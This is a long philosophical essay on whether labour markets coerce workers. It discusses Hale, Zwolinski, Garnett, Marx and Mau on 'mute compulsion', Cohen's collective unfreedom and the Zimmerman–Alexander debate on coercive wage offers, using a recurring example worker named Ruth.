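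She considers his argument "probably largely tactical". American courts were then striking down labour laws in the name of freedom. In 1905, for example, the Supreme Court struck down New York's limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Hale could answer such rulings just by showing that the unregulated bargain also rests on state force. The bakery owner's lawyers would then have to explain why the state should enforce his rights in full. Nearly everyone can explain why it should enforce your right to your kidneys, but people disagree about whether it should let the owner of the only mine in a valley set any terms.

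So Hale did not intend his argument about coercion to condemn markets by itself. According to the description of Fried's book, most of Hale's writing attacked the idea of natural property rights, and the two lines of argument together make up his case against libertarianism. In the Cato Unbound debate, Liam Murphy shows that libertarians could respond by saying directly that people have natural rights to property and to make whatever agreements they like, and that violating these rights needs special justification. This position is clear without the word "coercion", but its defenders have to argue for the rights, as Hale wanted. In *How to Do Away With Coercion in the Law*, the legal scholar R. George Wright argues for dropping the word from law altogether, because it has no reasonably determinate legal meaning and lawyers do not need it.

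Hale can also distinguish one labour market from another, although Zwolinski denies this. Hale wrote that an employer's threat to withhold wages is effective "in proportion to the difficulty" of getting a job elsewhere, so it is strong in a company town and weak in a town with many employers. He also allowed that transferring control of a factory might give people more or less "power of free initiative", much as traffic police restrict drivers but help them move about.

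These remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim that different systems always contain equal amounts of coercion, and Hale's admirers would do well to abandon that claim. When the state gives a machine to one person, it takes that machine from everybody else. But if the state forbids Ruth to sing in her own kitchen when nobody can hear her, it removes one of her options without giving anyone else a new one.

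### Weighing coercion by three factors

Zwolinski agrees with Hale that we can identify coercion without moral judgement. Someone coerces, in his sense, by restricting other people's options through power that an institution backs. A landslide that blocks a road does not coerce anybody, but a zoning law that blocks it does. How much the coercion matters is a separate, moral question, and he offers three factors for answering it:

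- the importance of the options that the person loses;
- the alternatives that she still has;
- the directness of the compulsion, which is greatest when someone takes control of her body and small when the law merely keeps her off a stranger's land.

He takes this two-step method from work on freedom by the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. Kramer holds that we can tell without making moral judgements whether a person is free to do a particular thing, but we need to know which freedoms matter to say how free she is overall.

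The definition is too narrow. A reader commenting on Zwolinski's summary of the article points out that a bandit who says "your money or your life" coerces his victim even though no institution backs him. Zwolinski himself treats a mugger as a standard case of serious coercion. Hale's concept covers both the mugger and the landlord, since he recognised that people coerce one another with and without the state's help.

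Zwolinski applies the factors to three cases. In one, a company town much like Ruth's, the worker's survival is at stake, she has no real alternatives, and the employer can fire her at will and govern much of her daily life. All three factors are high, so the coercion is serious.

The second case resembles Ruth's town with many employers and support for the unemployed. The worker still has to earn a living, so the options at stake are fairly important. But she has many alternatives, and no single employer has much control over her. Zwolinski concludes that property law still coerces her, but that this coercion matters much less.

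The third case is mandatory arbitration, in which an employer hires only people who agree to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Workers lose an important option, a jury trial, though people disagree about how important it is. The other two factors depend on the facts. Workers have few ways to avoid the clause if most employers in the industry demand it, but can look elsewhere if only some do. Whether the employer dominates its workers depends on their bargaining position and the wider labour market. Ahmari complains that arbitration can cost so much, and leave the employer with so much control, that workers cannot enforce their rights. Zwolinski takes the complaint seriously but does not think the factors can settle it without evidence about the industry.

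The same approach supports some regulations and counts against others. A mine safety rule restricts employers who have many other ways to run their business in order to protect workers who have few other ways to make a living. A licensing rule that keeps poor people out of a trade may restrict their livelihood and give them nothing in return. Property is also coercive, but Zwolinski thinks the coercion can be worthwhile if owners whose property is secure invest and so create more options for everyone. He adds that his account defends markets better than the libertarian one because it explains why a competitive market is better than a monopoly. On the libertarian account, only violations of rights are coercive, so neither need involve any coercion.

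### Do the three factors bring moral judgement back in?

Zwolinski openly accepts that deciding how much coercion matters involves moral judgement. He only wants to keep moral judgement out of identifying coercion. But his kidney test causes trouble for him too. A dying patient who cannot get a kidney loses the most important option there is and has no alternatives. On the first two factors, refusing him is as serious as anything the mining firm does to Ruth. Only the third factor is low, since nobody takes control of the patient's body.

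Zwolinski could say that the patient lost the option of using someone else's body, and that this option has little weight. But a libertarian could then say that a starving man loses the option of eating someone else's bread. To explain why the first description is fair and the second is not, we would have to say what each person has a right to, and Zwolinski criticises libertarians for relying on that.

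He could instead admit that the refusal is seriously coercive and argue that cutting out a kidney by force would be worse. This is probably his best answer, and it fits his view that we may use a lesser coercion to prevent a greater one. But he would then have to accept Hale's conclusion, which he thought nobody could accept.

The third factor, directness, should probably be split into physical control and arbitrary power, since a firm could have arbitrary power over its workers without touching anyone. The firm gets Ruth to work in the mine without physical force, by controlling the wages she needs for food. Zwolinski himself describes property as working at a distance in this way. Yet he rates the company town high on directness because the employer has arbitrary power over its workers, which Pettit and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson call domination.

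Even so, considering the three factors is more useful than simply arguing over whether markets are coercive, because people who disagree about property rights can still find out how many firms are hiring and what the unemployed live on.

### Coercion as a wrong and as a bad

Zwolinski also uses Garnett's distinction between coercion as a wrong, which can invalidate a contract, and coercion as a bad, which makes a person's life go worse. Zwolinski says property is always coercive in the second sense, because it restricts people's options. But Garnett denies that the bad of coercion consists in losing options. He imagines a prisoner who has grown afraid of life outside and wants to stay in jail. During a riot, another inmate threatens to beat her unless she escapes. Escaping gives her far more options, but the inmate has still coerced her.

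For Garnett, the bad consists in serving someone else's will. Leaving aside brute force and manipulation, A coerces B in this sense when three conditions hold:

- B does something because she believes that it is her only way to avoid an outcome beyond some threshold of badness;
- A deliberately got her to do it by helping to make this true, or by making her believe it falsely;
- A was not moved only by reasons that also move B.

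The third condition excludes someone who gives you a painkiller only to relieve your pain, since you both want that. If he also wants to test a new drug on you and you do not share that aim, you are subject to his will with respect to the test.

This account handles the earlier cases better than Hale's. A man who keeps his kidney is not trying to get the patient to do anything, so he does not coerce the patient unless he demands something in exchange, such as the patient's house. A farmer who fences a field does not coerce passers-by until he uses their need for the field to get something from them. The peanut seller does not coerce his customer, who can easily live without peanuts. On this view, the law of property makes coercion possible, but most ordinary purchases are not coerced.

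Coercion can also be a wrong without being a bad. In another of Garnett's examples, a customs official threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie unless he pays a $100 bribe. The traveller pays because a new tie would cost $110. The official has wronged him and owes him the money back, but the traveller could easily have refused, so he was never subject to the official's will.

Garnett then considers a worker in Ruth's position, who takes a hazardous, badly paid job because she would probably starve otherwise. The firm coerces her in the first sense only if it proposes to wrong her, and Garnett doubts that such firms generally do. The firm might go bankrupt if it paid more, and if it has a duty to help the poor, others may need the help more than she does. But he thinks one can reasonably say that it coerces her in the second sense, because it uses her need to make her serve its ends.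 Higher pay would not change this. The destitute man who sells his kidney would be as subject to the buyer's will for a million dollars as for $1,000, though it would be much harder to say that the buyer exploited him.

Garnett concludes that capitalists and socialists are probably both right about such workers, in different senses of the word. Someone who thinks politics should only prevent wrongs can dismiss the socialists' sense. Someone who thinks politics should also help people live well has to take it seriously, but to make a case against capitalism she would still have to weigh this harm against capitalism's benefits and show that another system would do better.

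If Ruth has a second acceptable job offer, she can refuse either firm, so neither subjects her to its will, even though she still has to work for one of them. Garnett therefore thinks that the extent to which employers coerce real workers depends largely on how often those workers have more than one acceptable offer. He also allows that capitalists as a class might coerce workers whom no single employer coerces, if it makes sense to say that a class has something like a will.

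## What did Marx mean by the "dull compulsion of economic relations"?

Garnett left open whether capitalists as a class might coerce workers whom no single employer coerces. Marx thought they had roughly this kind of power. Workers without property needed wages to live, so employers could usually keep a workforce without violence. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx called this pressure "the dull compulsion of economic relations". The phrase comes near the end of the book, in chapters on how peasants lost their land and became wage workers.

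### From whipping to wages

Marx argued that conquest, robbery and murder played a large part in dividing people into those who owned wealth and those who had only their labour to sell. He was attacking a story told by economists, in which some people long ago were hard-working and frugal while others were lazy, and the descendants of the lazy have had nothing to sell but their labour ever since. He compared this story to the doctrine of original sin. In England, his main example, landowners fenced in land that peasants had farmed and removed the peasants by fraud, violence or constant harassment, as Thomas More complained in *Utopia*.

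The new workshops could not hire these people as fast as they lost their land, and many became beggars or thieves. Parliament treated them as if they had chosen to be idle. Under Henry VIII, officials whipped able-bodied vagabonds, cut off half an ear at the second arrest and executed them at the third. A law of 1547 made anyone who refused to work the slave of whoever had reported him. Parliament also set maximum wages from 1349. Under an Elizabethan statute, an employer who paid more than the maximum faced ten days in prison, and a worker who accepted it faced twenty-one.

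Marx thought that employers needed this help from the state only while capitalism was young. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, few people worked for wages. Many peasants still had land, guilds protected craftsmen, and the demand for hired labour grew faster than the supply. Workers had good alternatives, so employers turned to the law. Later, most workers had neither land nor a guild, and the unemployed competed with them for jobs and kept wages low. Marx thought that workers complied partly out of need and partly because they had grown up seeing this arrangement as natural. Parliament repealed the wage laws in 1813. Employers still used direct force, Marx wrote, "but only exceptionally".

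### Free in two senses

According to Marx, an employer can find workers to hire only if they are free in two senses. They own their capacity to work, which he calls labour-power, and can sell it for a limited time to whomever they like. A slave cannot do this, and someone who sold her labour-power for life would become a slave. Workers are also "free" of any other property they could live on. If Ruth wanted to sell boots instead of her labour, she would need leather, tools, and enough food to last until she had made the boots and found a buyer.

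Marx accepts that employer and worker are equals before the law and that each signs the labour contract by choice, and he assumes for the sake of argument that the employer pays the full value of what he buys. He does not say that the contract is a fraud. Everything libertarians say about the bargain can therefore be true even if the worker has no other way to live. Marx writes that workers are "compelled to sell" their labour-power "voluntarily".

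In his earlier *Wage Labour and Capital*, Marx wrote that the worker belongs to the capitalist class rather than to any particular capitalist, since she can leave any one capitalist but not all of them. Cohen later questioned whether this is true of every individual worker.

### Mau's third form of power

Marx used the phrase in passing and never developed it into a theory. Søren Mau (2021), in *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations*, tries to build one from Marx's writings. Mau prefers "mute" to "dull" as a translation because this kind of power is hard to see or hear at work.

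Mau argues that most explanations of how capitalism survives mention only violence and ideology. Violence works because people want to avoid pain and death. Ideology works by changing what people think is just, natural or possible. Both act directly on the person. Mute compulsion, which Mau also calls economic power, acts on a person's surroundings and changes what they must do to stay alive. Suppose a landowner wants the people of a village to work in his mill. He could send armed men to fetch them, or pay a preacher to tell them that millwork is their duty. He could also fence off the common where they graze their animals and wait until they need his wages to live.

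Mau uses the term "vertical" for the power that owners have over people without property. A slave owner feeds his slaves and uses force to make them work, while a wage worker has to keep finding someone to hire her. Mau stresses that this power extends beyond wage earners. If Ruth's parents had a farm that could feed her, she would depend less on the mine, so employers rely on her relatives and neighbours having as little as she does. A housewife who cooks and raises children without pay also depends on an employer, through her husband's wage.

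Competition is the horizontal part of this compulsion, acting among owners as well as among workers. If one mill owner buys faster looms and cuts his prices, his rivals must match his prices or go bankrupt. Workers also compete for jobs, which helps employers lower pay.

Because owners compete for workers, Ruth can choose between them, and none of them owns her labour as a lord might own a serf's. But competition also pushes each owner to get as much work out of her as his rivals get out of their staff. Mau adds that owners' power grows as they use it. When employers split work into narrow tasks, workers lose the ability to make a whole product by themselves. Even if they seized their factory, they might control only one stage of a supply chain that runs through several countries.

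Unemployment adds to this power. When firms expand, they compete for workers and wages rise. Higher wages slow the expansion, firms hire fewer people, and wages fall again. Mau accepts this part of Marx's theory but doubts Marx's further claim that the number of unemployed must grow in the long run.

### Disputes over impersonal domination

*Michael Heinrich on Mute Compulsion*, the Marx scholar's foreword to Mau's book, contrasts the personal domination of slaves and serfs with the impersonal domination of legally free workers. Mau accepts this contrast but complains that writers in Heinrich's tradition often treat the power of capitalists over workers as secondary to the market's power over everyone. He answers that markets can govern a whole society only where most people have to sell their labour. This seems right. In a country where every farmer owned enough land to live on, farmers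 could still compete, but one who lost could feed himself from his own land.

Heinrich says that Mau's theory describes what is essential to capitalism in any country. This makes the theory less helpful for deciding how free a given worker is. Ruth is subject to mute compulsion both in the company town and in the town with many employers and good unemployment pay, and knowing that she lives under capitalism is not nearly enough to say how much her freedom differs between them.

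*Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, a paper in *Res Publica*, raises a different problem for both Heinrich and Mau about how much responsibility capitalists bear. Both read Marx as treating capitalists as "personifications" of capital, whose conduct depends heavily on competition. If a mill owner would go bankrupt by paying more, it is hard to blame him for the low wage. But owners can influence the rules under which they compete. Marx reports that under James I, some clothmakers who served as justices of the peace set the official wages for their own shops. An owner who does that, or who lobbies against unemployment pay, can hardly blame the market for his actions.

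### Doesn't everyone have to work to eat?

Marx argues that nature does not produce owners of money on one side and people with only their labour on the other. The worker's need for an owner's permission to work therefore has a historical cause. Crusoe also had to work to eat, which may make it seem unfair to blame capitalism for the compulsion, but he did not need an owner's permission to do so.

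Marx's history also shows that hunger alone does not turn people into wage workers. The vagabonds of the sixteenth century were hungry and landless, but there were too few jobs for them and they were not used to the discipline of wage work. Need makes people work for wages only when there are jobs and no easier way to live, and both conditions depend heavily on laws and institutions.

The objector can still say, as Hale did, that a worker in a state-owned factory would also need somebody's permission. Marx hoped that the producers would run the economy together instead of being ruled by it as a "blind power". That is an improvement only if workers have a real say. A miner assigned to a pit by a ministry may have less control over her life than Ruth has in a town with many employers. So Marx can explain why a worker's dependence on owners is not natural, but he still has to show that his alternative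 would make her less dependent on other people.

A guaranteed income for people without work would also reduce this dependence, though its effect would depend on its terms. Marx notes that English poor relief topped up farm workers' wages to the bare minimum. Such relief keeps a worker alive, but it lets her employer pay less than she needs to live and does not help her refuse the job.

### Can there be a power that nobody exercises?

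Nobody plans or directs a market as a whole, so one might doubt that it has power over anyone.

In *Living with the Invisible Hand* (2023), the philosopher Waheed Hussain argued that markets lead people into patterns of work and consumption while bypassing their judgement about whether those patterns are good. His reasons owe little to Marx's theory of class. He imagined three mice in a maze where a scientist opens and closes doors so that they keep running into each other, although each mouse always has more than one way to go. Hussain thought that changes in wages and prices open and close options for people in much the same way, except that nobody directs the changes.

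Franklin-Hall (2025), in *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, doubts that this is control. The scientist has an aim that means nothing to the mice, whereas market prices come from the choices of buyers and sellers, who are trying to get things they want. Even the efficiency that markets are supposed to promote consists in satisfying their preferences.

This answers the maze example well, but it works less well against Mau. Economists call an outcome efficient when no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. An outcome can be efficient while Ruth starves, if she owns nothing that anybody wants and feeding her would make someone else slightly worse off. How well a market serves a person's aims depends on what she has to sell. Hussain said relatively little about poverty and was more interested in how markets limit everyone, including executives.

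Franklin-Hall finds better arguments elsewhere in Hussain's book. One is that prices hide morally important facts. A patient cannot tell from a low price whether the drug company skipped a safety test. Another is that competition presses people to act against their own judgement. If a worker slows down, others will try to take her job. If an oil executive refuses on moral grounds to drill, he may lose his post to someone who will.

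These problems need different remedies. Better labels can help customers find out what a price doesn't show. Giving workers seats on company boards might make a firm attend to more than profit, but its rivals could still undercut it. Hussain proposed reducing that pressure through bodies in which investors, workers, consumers and others would set rules for a whole industry.

The pressure on Hussain's executive is much the same as Mau's horizontal power. Franklin-Hall does not think such pressure always gives people a serious complaint. If I have to work harder than I would like to keep my customers, I probably have no such complaint. But if competition leaves me without viable opportunities for job security or a life outside work, he thinks the market may be depriving me of my "rightful freedom". This test is at least partly moralised, because to apply it we have to decide what freedom people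 are entitled to.

Mau sometimes writes as if capital had plans, and the objection that nobody exercises the power of the whole market seems correct here. But individual people use the power that the market gives them. The manager in the company town decides whether to hire Ruth and on what terms, and he can ask a great deal because she has nowhere else to go, even if he did nothing to bring this about. The distribution of property and jobs is better understood as a source of power than as an agent that uses it. On most definitions of coercion, this distribution cannot coerce Ruth, though the manager who takes advantage of it might.

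### Did force ever leave the labour market?

Marx's claim that employers used direct force "only exceptionally" is hard to reconcile with the law of his time. Under Britain's Master and Servant law, a worker who broke his contract committed a crime, while an employer who did so faced only a civil suit. Marx notes in the same chapter that these provisions were still in full force in 1873.

Naidu and Yuchtman studied how employers used the law before Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875 in *Coercive contract enforcement* (2013). When the price of textiles, iron or coal rises for reasons outside a local labour market, firms there want more workers, and workers have more reason to leave for a better offer. Naidu and Yuchtman found that prosecutions rose at such times. After abolition, wages in counties that had seen more prosecutions rose more and responded more strongly to changes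 in labour demand.

Naidu and Yuchtman argue that workers got something in return, because the law let them commit to contracts with lower but steadier wages. If a worker could take the steady wage in bad years and walk out in good ones, few employers would offer it. A libertarian might therefore defend the law as enforcing a voluntary bargain. But a worker who wanted to leave still faced prosecution, and his earlier consent will do little to reassure anyone who thinks he signed because he had no acceptable alternative.

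The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first looked. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced all the original regression tables and then tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data. The results held up in 50% of these checks, and the test statistics, which indicate how clearly an effect stands out from chance, averaged 74% of their original size. The results were sensitive to allowing for good and bad years in each region, and to comparing Master and Servant prosecutions with prosecutions for other offences, a comparison that matters because courts may have been busier overall during booms.

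Even without the statistics, Marx was probably wrong to call direct force exceptional. Britain was a leading industrial economy, and its employers could still have a worker prosecuted for walking out. But Naidu and Yuchtman found that employers went to court more when workers were in demand, which is when economic need gave employers the least control. If they are right, this supports another part of Marx's account. He said something similar about the colonies, where he thought employers resorted to force because there were too few unemployed people to keep workers dependent.

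Mau thinks that capitalism always needs violence, ideology and economic power, though in varying proportions, and that the state keeps violence in reserve and uses it to protect property. It still matters to Ruth whether the police keep her out of the bakery or drag her back to the mine, even if, much as Hale argued, mute compulsion is just indirect violence because the police back it. After 1875, a British worker could walk out without being prosecuted for breaking his contract. He still lost his wages, and how much he would put up with to keep them depended on what else he could find.

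## Are workers forced to sell their labour if each of them could leave?

Marx wrote that a worker can leave any one capitalist but not the capitalist class as a whole. Yet some workers save or borrow enough to open a shop and stop working for wages. G. A. Cohen, who shared much of Marx's outlook, thought Marxists had to take these people seriously. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), he asked whether proletarians, who own no means of production and live by selling their labour power, are forced to sell it. He concluded that most individual workers in Britain were not, but that workers as a group were still unfree.

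### What Cohen means by "forced"

Cohen uses "forced" to mean that a person has no acceptable alternative. Olsaretti later used a similar idea to define voluntariness. Ruth could turn down every job and beg, but begging is not an acceptable way to live, so being able to beg does not show that she is free not to work.

Being forced to do something implies being free to do it. A robber cannot force Ruth to hand over a car if she doesn't have one. So when defenders of capitalism point out that workers, unlike slaves, are free to sell their labour, Cohen can agree and still say that workers are forced to sell it. In *G. A. Cohen's Vision of Socialism*, Nicholas Vrousalis notes that Cohen approvingly quotes Marx's remark that the time for which a worker is free to sell his labour power is the time for which he is forced to sell it. Vrousalis adds that if being forced is a kind of unfreedom, then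 some kinds of unfreedom require freedom.

Cohen was interested in one source of force, the relations of production. These are the relations of power people have over one another's labour and over land, tools and factories. Ruth controls her own labour power and nothing else she could live on. The relations of production force her to sell her labour if this position leaves her no acceptable alternative. They do not force her if she could easily start a business but stays in her job because she hates paperwork.

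Cohen argued that workers can be forced to sell their labour even if nobody in particular forces them, as Ruth was forced when the storm left her on the island. He added that, even if only people can force people, many people are involved here, because state officials deliberately uphold the property system. This is true even if the officials have no special sympathy for capitalists and would protect whatever system existed.

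In a later book, *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen distinguished the right to work for nobody from the power to do so. Modern law gives everyone the right, since it forbids slavery, but not everyone has the power: "Some can live without subordinating themselves, but most cannot."

### Workers who became shopkeepers

Some people who start with nothing become able to live without a boss, which is awkward for the claim that most people lack the power to do so. Cohen's main example was immigrants who arrived in Britain with little money and became small shopkeepers, often by keeping their shops open for very long hours. Most of them began in the same position in the relations of production as any other worker, so that position cannot have ruled out leaving. If it did not force them to go on selling their labour, it seems not to have forced the other workers who shared it either.

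Some workers are too ill to run a shop or have to look after relatives, but Cohen claimed only that most workers could leave. If most new shops fail and leave their owners in debt, opening one may not be an acceptable alternative to a steady wage, even though a few owners do well. Cohen relied on a familiar fact about British high streets, and we would need figures on savings, loans and business failures to know how many workers it applies to.

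Many Marxists would say that workers who become shopkeepers don't prove that workers are free to leave, because there could never be enough shops for everybody. Cohen agreed that there could never be enough shops, but he didn't think this showed that any particular worker was forced to stay.

### Ten people and one key

He explained why with a story about ten people in a locked room. The only way out is a heavy door. The only key is also heavy, and it lies at various distances from them. Any of them could pick it up, carry it to the door and, with considerable effort, get out. But a jailer has fitted the door with sensors so that it will open just wide enough to let one person through. It will then close, and nobody left inside will be able to reopen it, so at least nine people will stay in the room.

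None of the ten tries to leave. They may be comfortable in the room, or lazy, or each may wrongly believe that the others would stop him. Cohen says their reasons do not matter, so long as nobody would interfere if one of them went for the key.

Each of the ten could take the key and leave, because none of the other nine is going to take it. Each is therefore free to leave, and nothing forces him to stay, even though they could not all leave.

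But each person is free to leave only if the others do not leave. If one walks out, the other nine lose their chance. Cohen calls this collective unfreedom. A group is collectively unfree to do something if its members cannot all do it, and the smaller the share who could, the greater the unfreedom.

We can put this more exactly. Let N be the number of people in the group, k the largest number who could leave, and m the number who are trying to. The group is collectively unfree to leave when

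k < N.

Someone who is not trying to leave is nevertheless individually free to do so, as far as numbers are concerned, when

m < k,

because there would still be a way out for her if she tried. In the room, N is 10, k is 1 and m is 0, so both conditions hold. If one person sets off with the key, m becomes 1 and the other nine are no longer free to leave.

Cohen thought both conditions also held for British workers. There were more ways out of the working class than workers trying to use them, so each worker was free to leave. But there were far fewer ways out than workers. He thought this shortage was built into capitalism, because capitalist firms need a large hired workforce and could not survive if most workers became shopkeepers. So workers are collectively unfree to stop selling their labour, as Marx held, but he was wrong to think that each of them is individually forced to sell it.

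### Is each worker really free to leave?

In "Cohen on Proletarian Unfreedom", George Brenkert challenged the inference that each worker is free to leave the working class because some ways out remain unused. Cohen restated and defended the argument in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985).

Many ordinary freedoms depend on other people doing nothing, so a person can be free even when her freedom depends on this. I am free to sit on an empty park bench, but I would not be if three strangers had just sat down on it. The people in the room can also be free to leave even if they think they cannot get out. A prisoner whose cell door was unlocked all night was free to leave, even if he never tried the handle.

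A better reason for doubt is that a spare exit may not be open to everyone. Suppose there are a hundred shops for sale in Ruth's region and only sixty buyers. If the banks lend only to homeowners, and Ruth rents, the forty unsold shops are no use to her. The surplus of shops shows that other workers are not keeping Ruth in her job, but something else still might be. Everyone in Cohen's room is physically able to lift the key, so to apply the story to workers, he has to assume that most of them could afford to leave.

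The philosopher Douglas Ehring objected that Cohen had not shown individual workers to be free. He thought freedom and coercion come in degrees in cases like this, so there is no definite yes or no answer to whether workers are forced to sell their labour. But he held that individual workers have less freedom in selling it, contrary to the spirit of Cohen's conclusion. This seems right about Ruth. With a year's wages in the bank and a cousin who runs a shop, she would be much freer to leave her job than a colleague with debts and three children, though both might find it hard. Cohen could accept this and still hold that workers are collectively unfree, because the number who could leave together may still be small, however hard or easy it is for each of them.

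### Is there collective unfreedom under every system?

The political philosopher John Gray, who thought that capitalist institutions best promote freedom, criticized Cohen in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (1988). He thought Cohen had conflated three claims: that private property makes workers unfree, that workers suffer collective unfreedom, and that they are forced to sell their labour power. Gray argued that collective unfreedom exists under every economic system, so it does not distinguish capitalism from the others.

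Collective unfreedom is common. Each customer of a bank can withdraw all her savings today, but only if most of the others leave theirs in. Nobody thinks the bank is therefore coercing its customers. Gray points out that Cohen himself had approvingly quoted the social theorist Jon Elster's remark that such structures "pervade social life".

Cohen answered that some collective unfreedom is nothing to regret, and that what matters is what people have to do because of it. Workers have to take orders from others, who thereby control their working lives. This is reasonable, but it means the locked-room example is not by itself an objection to capitalism. Cohen also needs to show that working under an owner's orders is bad, and that another system would let more people avoid it.

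Gray had grounds for doubting that socialism would. He cited evidence that the Soviet state enforced social divisions, and he quoted a concession from the Marxist-influenced philosopher Jeffrey Reiman. Reiman wrote that competing centres of power may leave people room to be free, and that state ownership might leave them less able to resist or escape force. He concluded that some achievable form of capitalism might be morally better than any achievable form of socialism. If the state is the only employer, a worker cannot leave it for another employer or for a shop of her own.

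Cohen wanted democratic socialism, so the Soviet Union is not a fair test of his ideal. But a worker in a democratic economy may also have to follow a majority decision that she voted against.

Gray's objection is less damaging if we use Cohen's idea to compare one kind of capitalism with another. Cheap loans for cooperatives or a basic income large enough to live on would raise the number of workers who could leave together. A licensing rule that keeps poor people from opening food stalls would lower it. Two capitalist countries can therefore both have some collective unfreedom but differ greatly in how many people could stop working for a boss.

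### When an employer keeps you from something better

Cohen's argument does not show that any employer coerces anyone, because that depends on what the employer did. Zimmerman illustrated his test with the kidnapping factory owner on the island, then applied it to capitalism. By this test, a wage offer is coercive when capitalists keep workers from a feasible alternative that the workers would strongly prefer.

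This makes the answer depend on history. Zimmerman suggests that many early mill workers had been better off in their villages. If some workable village life survived, and the capitalist class kept them from returning to it, the mills' offers were coercive. Later, industry may have made some workers richer than they would have been in the villages, at a time when socialism was not feasible. If so, their wage offers were not coercive compared with the alternatives outside capitalism. Whether today's offers are coercive depends partly on whether democratic socialism is feasible, which Zimmerman did not try to settle. The account has the strange result that Ruth cannot know whether her employer is coercing her until economists have settled that question.

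It is easier to investigate whether capitalists have kept workers from something better. Zimmerman thought that they might do so by breaking unions, lobbying for laws that weaken them, opposing safety rules or threatening to move their factories. He also described how workers and local supporters in Youngstown, Ohio, tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was about to close. A study had found the plan essentially viable, but nobody would lend them the money. Zimmerman was unsure whether the lenders had prevented an alternative or had merely failed to help with one. If they had only failed to help, he thought the resulting wage offers were at most exploitative.

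### Alexander's $10,000 a week

The distinction between preventing and not helping was the weak point in Zimmerman's test. In *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), Alexander imagined that a university offers him $10,000 a week to teach. He would much rather write cheques on the university's bank account and not teach, but the university actively prevents this. By Zimmerman's test, the offer seems coercive. So does nearly every other offer, under capitalism or socialism, because nearly everyone would rather have all of society's wealth and other people prevent it.

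Alexander considered three ways to limit what counts as preventing:

- **Acts and omissions.** This does not help, because even the island factory owner who kidnapped nobody acts to keep the stranded man out of his safe.
- **Moral rights.** We could say that an owner who withholds only what is rightfully his prevents nothing. But then we have to decide who is entitled to what before we can decide who is coerced, which Zimmerman wanted to avoid.
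- **A world without the employer.** We could say that he prevents the worker from having something only if she would have had it had he never existed. He then prevents nothing by keeping her out of a factory that would not exist without him. But he does prevent something by keeping her off land that she could otherwise have had. The trouble is that she does the same to him if she gets the land. If they split it, and each would strongly prefer to have it all, each coerces the other by offering a job.

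Alexander concluded that capitalism and socialism should be judged by how justly they distribute property, and that arguing about coercion was irrelevant.

One of Zimmerman's two replies in *More on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983) was that we should compare the offer with what the worker could expect from trying to get the alternative. Someone who tried to seize all of society's wealth would almost certainly fail, so he would do better to accept the $10,000. But he would fail largely because other people would stop him. A slave may also have little hope of escape because his owner has dogs and guards, but this hardly makes the owner's offers less coercive.

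His better reply was that an employer coerces a worker only if he stops her from producing or obtaining something better by her own efforts, alone or with others. Stopping her from taking what he holds is not enough. Suppose the man stranded on the island starts to build a boat from driftwood that belongs to nobody, and the factory owner sends his men to smash it. The owner's job offer is now coercive, even if he had nothing to do with the kidnapping. It is also coercive if he quickly buys up all the driftwood to keep the man from building a boat. The university does not block such efforts when it protects its bank account.

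Zimmerman added a case in which the employer only refuses to trade. An owner is about to sell his factory when he learns that the buyers are workers who want to run it as a cooperative. He would have sold to anyone else, but he refuses them because he does not want workers to have a way out of wage labour. Zimmerman counts this as preventing them from leaving wage labour, because the owner departs from what he would normally have done. Rothbard would say that the owner has only declined an exchange, as he is entitled to do.

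These cases make the idea of a coercive offer much clearer, but they depend on driftwood that nobody owns. In most places, all the land and materials a worker could use have owners. If Ruth tries to plant potatoes on the firm's unused field, we can describe her as producing her own food or as taking the firm's land. Under the second description, the firm does not coerce her by removing her. To choose between these descriptions, we have to know who owns the field, and perhaps whether they should own it. So the $10,000 example does not refute Zimmerman's account, but Alexander was right that it is hard to define a coercive offer without relying on property.

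Zimmerman still had a good answer to the suggestion that we stop arguing about coercion. Supporters of capitalism often claim that it protects liberty better than socialism does. If both systems contained about the same amount of coercion, socialists would have rebutted that claim, whatever we thought about justice.

### From a class to a single contract

Reiman (1987), in *Exploitation, force, and the moral assessment of capitalism*, combined Marx's point about force with Cohen's point about choice. Reiman held that capitalism replaces overt force with "force built into the very structure of the system of ownership", which is why the force is hard to see. Marx's "dull compulsion" is similar, but Reiman leaves more room for individuals to choose where they end up. The system of ownership ensures that most people without property will work for people who have it, but not which of them will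 do so or for whom. In a game of musical chairs with ten players and nine chairs, any given player might get a chair, but the rules ensure that someone will be left standing, and the players' speed and luck determine who it is. Structural force is therefore compatible with some workers becoming shopkeepers.

It is much harder to infer from this that a particular employer coerces a particular worker. Suppose that twenty bakeries in Ruth's town offer the same wage for the same work, and that a workable socialism would suit her much better. As Zimmerman points out, removing one bakery's offer would leave Ruth's choice exactly the same, so that offer does not coerce her. It can count as coercive only if we imagine the town without any wage offers of that type. Zimmerman thought that we could sometimes make this second comparison and still say that the individual employer coerces the worker. But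 if a baker has never broken a union or lobbied against a cooperative, it is hard to see why he should be called a coercer because other employers have.

In his reply to Alexander, Zimmerman concedes that he had paid too little attention to coercive circumstances, and that a system might force people to accept wage offers even though no identifiable person or group coerces them. This offers a better way to describe the baker, since Ruth may be forced to work for someone even if the baker has not coerced her into working for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation similarly distinguishes a single unfair transaction from a set of rules that unfairly benefits one group at another's expense.

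Unlike the baker, a firm that closed the road to the company town helped create the need that makes Ruth accept its terms. Cohen's argument would apply to Ruth even if every employer were considerate and she could change jobs in an afternoon, since she would still need to work for one of them. It therefore cannot show how much any one employer could make her do, which depends on what she would lose if that employer dismissed her.

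## How does an employer gain power over workers who are free to quit?

The threat of dismissal is useful to an employer only if dismissal would hurt the worker. It would not in the standard textbook market, which economists call Walrasian after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. Contracts in this market are complete, meaning that they cover everything either side cares about, including how hard Ruth works, and a court enforces them at no cost. Wages settle where everyone who wants a job at the going rate has one. If a bakery dismisses Ruth, she can start at another that afternoon on the same terms, and the bakery can replace her just as quickly. Since neither loses anything by parting, neither can win concessions by threatening to end the job.

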